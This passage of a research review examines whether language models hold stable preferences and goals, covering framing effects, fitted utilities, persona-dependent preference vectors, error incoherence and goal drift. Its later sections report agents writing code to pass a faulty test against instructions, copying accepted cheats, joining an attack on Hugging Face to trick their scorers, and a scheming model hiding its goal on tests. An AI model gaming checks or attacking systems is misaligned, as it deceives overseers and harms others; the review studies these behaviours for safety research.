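They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who chose how many cards to read. Students who read no more than one card chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. Those who read more showed no clear gap. But the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so these results do not show that reading the cards reduced framing effects in people.

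### Problems that calculation does not settle

Two other studies suggest that reasoning models' resistance to framing effects, seen with Ge and colleagues' gambles, depends on the problem. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one example, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will have a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

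The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it went from yes to no or the reverse in only 0.6%. Most often, a model was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and advised against the action when it gave the chance of failure. Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34% of the time between the two wordings.

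The wording changed the advice of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 33% of cases each, although both can reason before they answer. GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, at 63%, and Qwen3-VL-235B the least, at 22%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much reasoning the models did, so this is not a clean test of whether reasoning helps. These problems also differ from Ge and colleagues' gambles. The startup example, for instance, does not say how much the user stands to gain, so the model cannot calculate whether she should invest.

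A change of advice may not always be a mistake. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may be signalling that she is worried, and a human adviser might take the hint. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, the advice changed in only 7% of cases, about as often as when they repeated the same prompt. The models could have been making a mistake or responding to the hint, because stating both probabilities makes the arithmetic explicit and also removes the hint. When the researchers instead told the models to ignore the framing, the advice still changed in 23% of cases.

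*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) used stories in which three options had the same expected payoff but different levels of risk. In one, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game. Five models chose the safest strategy 89% of the time when the score was tied, and the riskiest one 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. The reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on shifted about as much as the others.

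These two situations differ in more than wording. If only winning matters, a coach who is 15 points behind has little reason to settle for conceding half a point less, so taking a risk makes sense. The story is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect. In another story, about a career change, all five models instead took fewer risks in the loss version, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to gamble when facing losses.

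Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical symbols, and both said every time that they were indifferent between the options. In the working that Payne quotes, o3 treats the value of a gain or loss as proportional to its size. This assumes risk neutrality, which left little room for a framing effect. In the military stories, o3 calculated the expected payoffs correctly about 85% of the time, but its choices still differed between the gain and loss versions. Because the expected payoffs were equal, its choices had to depend on something else in the story.

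### Imitation, error or a real disposition

These effects may occur because models imitate human writing. The outbreak results fit this explanation, and so does the Qwen model's answer about impulse control when it played a heroin user. That answer resembles what people write about recovery more than what heroin users chose in the original study. Imitation may also explain why some models show larger framing effects than people do, since textbooks tend to present the disease problem as a striking and reliable result. But the researchers didn't trace any answers back to the training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

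Alternatively, the effects may be errors that better reasoning would remove. Results from the pairs of open-weight models support this view for gambles in which one option pays more on average. In a related 2024 study, the psychologist William Hayes and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between options, with a record of past payoffs in the prompt. The models tended to favour options that had paid more than the alternatives shown beside them, even over options that had paid more in absolute terms. This bias, known as relative value encoding, disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate expected payoffs. However, reasoning does not always help. The small Qwen model's reasoning led it to turn down $620, and models that can reason still gave different advice when the wording changed.

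The effects might also come from a real disposition to value outcomes relative to a reference point. If so, a model's loss aversion in one set of problems should predict its choices in others. The results so far make this unlikely for most of the models. Paraphrases changed the size of the effect, the career story reversed its direction, and GPT-4.1's gap almost disappeared when the problem had no outbreak and the model could read the cards. Llama 4 Maverick is the best candidate, because its gap was large with every number of cards and in both the original and mirrored scenarios. Even if it has this disposition, its ranking of the safe and risky options would change with the wording, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's students.

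A combination of imitation and error seems most plausible. When a calculation shows that one option is better, a capable reasoning model chooses that option. When the options tie or a number needed for the calculation is missing, the model may rely on associations it learned from text, and the wording can then affect its choice. If this is right, reasoning models should still show framing effects in Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak and storm scenarios, where the safe and risky options save the same number on average.

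## Whether fitted preferences carry over to behaviour

Many of a language model's rankings stay the same when the questions are reworded, but a stable ranking may affect only the model's answers to similar questions. A model that reliably picks saving 60 giant pandas over saving one cockroach might still do nothing extra for pandas when it had the chance. Forecasts of AI behaviour depend on whether preferences carry over from answers to actions, because researchers usually fit utilities to short answers and then want to know what the model will do in its work.

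### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted preferences carry over to behaviour. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each area, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. On average, these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

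Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries in both orders, without seeing the outcomes attached to them.

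If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries with the preferred prize should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects:

| Entry | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
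| Preferred prize | Less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Preferred prize | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | Same prompt without the request | 76.8% |
| Told it is a "world-class" writer | Told it is a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The effort request improved the entries, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Both versions of that prompt promised money for a children's hospital, so the models were not already doing their best for a good cause. This rules out one explanation for why entries did not differ with the number of lives at stake, which is that the models had no aversion to effort and did their best whether one life or a thousand depended on the result.

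The request may have worked partly as a style instruction, since it led to longer texts with rarer words. That would not support the idea that preferences act as incentives, because a writer who wanted the prize could have made the same changes without being told.

Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce more wins either. In the 10% of comparisons with the largest differences, the preferred prize won 57.3% of the time, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, attributes this to the policy prizes. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, as they did for harmful prizes such as research on bioweapons. They wrote no better for policies they ranked high than they did when the prompt named no outcome.

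### What the null result leaves open

The judges declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 main comparisons, and the confidence interval for the rest does not rule out a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of cost. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the result for essays. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success rates were 57.7% with a preferred prize, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none. These rates add little evidence, because a strong request for effort did not raise scores on that test either.

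The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. Suppose a model gives probability q to the sponsor being real, and trying harder would raise its chance of winning by Δp. Its expected gain from trying harder is

q · Δp · [u(prize) − u(no prize)]

If q is 0.01 and Δp is 0.1, the gain is only a thousandth of the difference in utility, so even an expected-utility maximiser that cared about saving 1,000 lives might have little reason to improve its essay.

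A commenter on the forum post raised this possibility. The reply was that harmful prizes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The written reasoning is the better evidence, because a mention of bioweapons could trigger caution learned in training whether or not the model believes that anyone will build them.

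### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that fitted preferences predict some behaviours better than others. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings agreed closely with those implied by the choices, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

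In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. Their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The advice task is a fairly easy test, because asking which recipient the user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences.

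Refusals are more informative, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models more often refused to give donation advice when it involved less preferred recipients (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three models also gave different reasons depending on the recipient. When they refused advice involving the most preferred recipients, they nearly always said the choice was a personal decision. For the least preferred, they said this in only 51% to 61% of refusals, and in many others they said they had to stay neutral.

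Slama and colleagues then had the models answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they liked the recipient more, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but with only ten recipients per model they could easily have missed a small one.

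They offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may overwhelm other preferences when a user needs a correct answer, or the preferences may be learned associations that influence what a model recommends without giving it a goal to pursue. The difference matters for safety because, if helpfulness is suppressing the preferences, they could have more influence in a model with weaker helpfulness training.

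### Preferences that slip into other answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the consequences of an answer can change what a model says even when the user asks for accuracy. Models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was each model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should have landed on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

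Most of the models recognised the note about the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, so they could respond to it without finding its story believable. This weakens disbelief as an explanation of Zhou and Ackerman's result. Disbelief could still play a part, because the bias shrank on average when Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation.

In another experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities. In new conversations, a user then asked them to pick between two of the activities at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The ratings may partly reflect what the model thought would be good for the user, since its ratings of users' welfare were very similar. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at length.

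In these results, preferences clearly affect behaviour when the model's answer itself selects an outcome, such as when it recommends a charity or chooses a number above a threshold, but they have little effect when the model would have to do better work to make a preferred outcome more likely.

One exploratory experiment goes against this pattern. Betley and colleagues told models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models tended to persist longer for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

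The difference may be partly because Δp, in the formula for the gain from effort, is larger for the transfer. Giving up on a transfer makes failure certain, whereas a slightly worse essay might still win. The models attempting transfers were also different from the ones that wrote for prizes, and mostly more capable. But a model might stop sooner because it is wary of a recipient, so the correlations do not establish that liking a recipient causes the extra effort.

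### Stated values and actions

The oldest of these comparisons, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), measured how well models' general values agreed with their decisions in particular cases, across a range of cultures and social situations. GPT-3.5-turbo's agreement scores were mostly below 0.25, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, 0.653. Both models are much less capable than the best current ones, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several later comparisons with similar results, including one in which a model's values looked consistent or inconsistent depending on how the researchers asked.

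Some of these gaps are between two kinds of statement. Gu, Wang and Han asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told them that they controlled a trolley and had to decide whether to divert it. Wang and colleagues object that the second case was still hypothetical, since the model had no reason to think the trolley existed. A difference between the answers would show that the model is sensitive to context, as framing effects do, but not what it does when its choice has consequences.

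Abels and colleagues compared 15 standard tests of preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and another person, with choices in their three social dilemmas. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict choices in the dilemmas, although parameters fitted to one dilemma partly predicted choices in the others. The tests are meant to isolate one concern at a time, whereas a player in a dilemma must weigh its own earnings against fairness and the environment.

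### Preferences that change with the character

A model can also play different characters, or personas. It answers as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can tell it to be a mathematician or a villain. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to see what happens to their preferences when the persona changes.

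They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility to each task. They then looked for a formula that could predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity just after it had read the task:

û = w · x + b

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity, and w, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector, contains a weight for each number. For tasks left out of the fit, the predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94. They were only slightly less accurate for left-out topics. A similar formula based on another model's representation of the text did worse, so the preference vector seems to capture more than what the task is about.

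In Gemma, the vector also affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activity on one task's text and subtracted it from the activity on the other's. Depending on the direction, the model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Mazeika and colleagues did not run this causal test on their own formulas.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the preference vector only to the assistant, but its predictions also had a correlation of +0.24 with Gemma's utilities when Gemma played an evil character. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a vector that only recorded what the assistant likes would have predicted the evil character's choices about that badly. Gilg and colleagues also used the vector to score harmful and harmless versions of the same conversations. The table shows the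 average score for the harmful version minus the average for the harmless one.

| | Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Formula based on the text alone | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector's sign changed with the character, which suggests that Gemma uses some of the same internal mechanisms to represent whatever its current character favours. Adding the vector made Gemma's open-ended answers more evil when it played the evil character, but had no measurable effect of this kind when it played the assistant.

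Gilg and colleagues could make the evil character choose a harmless task by adding the vector to that task's text. This suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If that were its only effect, adding it should always push the character towards harmful tasks.

On this evidence, a fitted ranking belongs mainly to the character, while the model supplies part of the mechanism that turns the ranking into a choice. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear sign of one. The characters' rankings were still partly related. Of the 15 characters in their initial survey, only the evil one had utilities opposed to the assistant's. Slama and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models' values stayed stable under various persona prompts.

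The shared mechanism is less certain. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the evil character but did not reverse. Adding the vector also did not control Qwen's choices as it did Gemma's, and the vector did not carry over to a version of Qwen made sadistic by further training rather than by a prompt.

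### What a defender of the utility model can say

A defender of the expected-utility model can make the character part of the state and replace u(o) with u(o, c), where o is the outcome and c is the character. An evil character's preference for harmful tasks then no longer contradicts the assistant's preference for harmless ones. This also works for instructions if c includes everything in the prompt that specifies how the model should behave.

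A utility function that depends on which character the model is playing can do more than restate the model's choices. For 100 outcomes and seven characters, the function needs 700 numbers, while a list of every pairwise choice would need 34,650. Its predictions can also be proved wrong, provided the observer identifies the character before seeing the choice. If the observer decides that a model was playing a villain because it did something villainous, the function does not explain the choice.

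Measurements of the assistant then no longer predict what an unfamiliar character will do. An observer would have to measure each new character, or know in advance how a description of it changes the utilities. The preference vector partly predicts the choices of characters that Gilg and colleagues left out of the fit, but it does so from activity recorded while the model is already playing the character. Before deployment, an observer would still have to work out which character the model will adopt.

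A defender can also argue that helpfulness is part of the utility function and usually outweighs everything else. In symbols, the model might maximise

U = H + ε · u(o)

where H is how well it serves the user and ε is a small weight on its preference between outcomes. This would explain why preferences show up when a user asks for a random choice, since H then barely distinguishes the options. It could also explain the giraffe estimates, where many different answers seem defensible.

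It works less well for Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, where both terms increased with essay quality, so a preferred prize should have added at least a little to the model's effort. The defender can reply that ε was too small to matter, or that the models did not believe in the prize. But if ε and q can be given any value after the results are in, no result would count against the theory. To test the reply, an observer could estimate ε from a model's supposedly random choices, ask it separately how likely it thinks the sponsor is to pay (q), and then predict how much its essays will improve.

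## Whether AI agents pursue one goal consistently through long tasks

Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote one short text at a time, whereas an agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions. If the result is not what its user wanted, the agent may have consistently pursued the wrong goal, or its behaviour may have varied too much for any single goal to explain. A competent agent with a fixed but mistaken goal should usually fail in the first way.

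In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is of each kind. The title refers to co-author Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one goal.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared the results. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The two add up to the total error:

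Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, while a value near 1 means its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

Suppose two models each get 70% of the questions right on a test with four options per question. Model 1 always gets the same 70% right, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Model 2 has a 70% chance of getting any question right and a 10% chance of choosing each wrong option. We can write an answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other three, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct answer. A wrong answer differs from the correct one in two places, so its error is 2, and both models have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

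Model 1's answers never vary, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Model 2's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives

bias² = 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12

variance = 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48

Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. (The study's main measure uses logarithms of probabilities, but this version gave similar results.)

The difference matters in practice because averaging reduces variance. If Model 2 answers each question four times and we average the answers, its variance falls by three quarters to 0.12 and its total error falls to 0.24. Averaging doesn't reduce Model 1's error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini that averaging reduces variance at this rate. An agent acting in the world can seldom average over several attempts, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

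### Reasoning length and model size

The tasks included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Error on the software repairs was measured by which tests the repaired code passed. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which now have stronger successors.

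In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

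Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser started at a random point on a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow valley and moved downhill in steps of fixed length. Each transformer learned to predict the next step from the current position and was then tested on descending by itself. Larger transformers ended up closer to the bottom. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so although the total error shrank, more of what remained was due to randomness.

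Suppose, for instance, that bias² and variance both start at 1, and that each doubling of model size divides bias² by four and variance by two. After three doublings, bias² is 0.016 and variance is 0.125. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 89%, but total error has fallen by 93%.

The evidence from Sohl-Dickstein's original survey is weaker. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that people may find the plans of intelligent creatures harder to recognise. He also points out that a less coherent agent can still be more effective if it is more capable. For example, an agent that applies 30% of a capability of 100 to its goal achieves more than one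 that applies 80% of a capability of 10.

### Objections to the study

Critics object that high error-incoherence is not reassuring if total error is tiny. A model that almost always succeeds and occasionally slips at random would score close to 1, even though it could be an extremely effective optimiser. A useless model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. One co-author replied that the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. If a powerful model with mostly random errors did pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue, it would at least not do so consistently across copies or over time.

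That reply holds only if errors on tests resemble errors in the situations people worry about. A schemer still waiting for power would make only ordinary mistakes on a science exam, and those could be mostly random. Its failures would count as bias once it acted on its real goal, as the co-author rightly says, but an exam gives it no reason to do that. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

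Long attempts at a question may also reach a wider range of answers than short attempts at the same question because some wrong answers need a longer argument to seem plausible. The variation would then come from the question, whatever the model's goals were. The correlation between length and inconsistency would still hold, but it would be harder to conclude that long reasoning causes inconsistency.

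Another critic argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Only the last concerns the agent's preferences. The critic suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should correct the first failure but not the others. This test is useful for fitting a utility function because an agent that forgets its goal can behave in the same way as one that changes it.

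Critics also complained that the paper emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues revised their summary after the criticism, and it describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the results.

### What random errors say about fixed goals

An agent that competently pursued one wrong goal would produce similar unwanted results on every attempt, so its error-incoherence would be low. The high error-incoherence on long tasks is therefore evidence that most of these models' errors did not come from such a goal.

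The effect of length strengthens this conclusion. Suppose each step an agent takes adds a random error with variance v and a steady push b in the wrong direction. After n steps,

variance = n·v

bias² = (n·b)² = n²·b²

With v = 1 and b = 0.1, variance makes up 99% of the error after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. Even a slight pull towards the wrong target should therefore cause most of the error in a long task, and error-incoherence should fall, but in the study it rose. This is only a rough argument, because the formula fits an agent moving through open space better than one answering exam questions, where the error cannot grow without limit.

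The results are much weaker evidence about whether the models had fixed goals of the intended kind. A model could aim for the correct answer every time and still give different wrong answers because its beliefs vary, as they did when Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned repeatedly about the same patient.

Some wrong goals would also produce varied errors. A coding agent that wanted only to finish quickly might leave out a different feature on each attempt, and the measure would record this as variance even though the agent's goal never changed. Conversely, consistent errors do not establish that an agent has a goal, because they may come from a simple habit, as the CoinRun agent's errors may have.

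Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a newer benchmark of 544 elementary questions that directly tests whether models can answer correctly every time, including when the question changes slightly. Requiring consistency would not lower the score of a model that always failed the same questions. But if errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model with 95% accuracy on a single try would get all five of five tries right only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A drop like this would be evidence of unreliable ability, not of unstable goals, because the model could be trying to answer correctly on every attempt.

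### Goal drift

Experiments on goal drift test goals more directly by giving an agent an explicit goal and measuring whether it departs from that goal during a long run. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the agent manages a simulated investment fund. It is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal than it does in a run without pressure. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

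In one experiment, agents told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no orders to switch. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one.

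The high scores do not necessarily mean that the agents' goals changed. Some of the emails came from the fund's stakeholders, and a human manager might reasonably take their wishes into account unless told not to. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they presented the other goal as a way of being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into models.

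In a harder experiment, agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its instructions almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already held. Failing to sell was the more common form of drift in the other models too.

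To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents imitate the record of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

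Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and scored each agent's current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps, as long as the instructions were explicit.

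These models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment.

Some of this drift may be confusion about the task. After a long first phase, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions did not make clear that existing holdings counted towards the budget, and stopped drifting when the instructions made this clear. An observer who looked only at the portfolio might conclude that such an agent valued both profit and low emissions, when it had misunderstood what to sell.

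Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions halfway through a run, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profit, but Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The kind of agent Omohundro describes would try to keep its first goal, and reasoning should help it do so. The two models that kept maximising profit were therefore probably following the pattern of their earlier actions.

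Error-incoherence is not a general measure of goal stability, because it can miss drift that repeats across runs. If an agent begins every run by maximising profit and ends every run by minimising emissions, its errors are the same each time, so they count as bias even though its apparent goal changes within each run.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

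In the first experiments, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna either worked alone or in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before the record had any entries | 33% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

Vaid traced most of the difference between the first two rows to one statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

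A defender of the utility model could explain much of this without any change of goal. On this account, the agents always wanted their work to be accepted and also gave some weight to the rules, and the sentence and the record changed their beliefs about what would be accepted and how seriously anyone took the rule. This explanation predicts that agents will copy a cheat less often if they learn that it failed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance did reduce copying, from 96% to 68%.

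But 68% is far above the 7% of agents that cheated when working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still contains working code, so it may have shown agents a method they would not otherwise have thought of. The agents may also have been imitating whatever they saw, as the investment agents seem to have done. Vaid's results are compatible with both explanations.

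The tendency to cheat depended heavily on the contents of the agent's current conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On these networks' second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

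Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A stable preference for following the rule would explain this, though Vaid tested only one kind of rule. A utility function fitted to GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone would have badly mispredicted how the same model behaved in a team.

### Evidence of sustained pursuit

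Despite these failures, agents are completing increasingly long tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that current agents can complete certain tasks that would take humans weeks. No agent could do this if its goal changed every few hours or its random errors accumulated without correction, so agents must notice and repair many of their own mistakes. The vending simulation also suggests that agents can pursue a goal consistently, since Claude Opus 5 kept raising its bank balance through a simulated year of business, whereas Claudius could not keep to a discount policy for a week.

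Agents can also persistently pursue something their developers did not intend. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, most commonly to learn how their evaluation was scored so that they could trick the scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation with METR. A motive shared by so many agents looks more like bias than variance. It also resembles the reward-seeking that training can favour, but the agents were in contact, so they may have acquired the motive from one another, as Vaid's agents acquired cheating.

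Long, successful runs show that an agent can hold a goal for the duration of a task, but not that it will carry the same goal into the next one. GPT-5.1 was the most steadfast agent that Menon and colleagues tested. It resisted pressure for 30 steps and recovered from another model's drift. But when they rewrote its instructions, it dropped its original goal and pursued the opposite one just as reliably. A utility function that includes the current instructions, like the one that includes the character a model is playing, would predict both behaviours, while a function that gave profit a fixed value would predict only the first.
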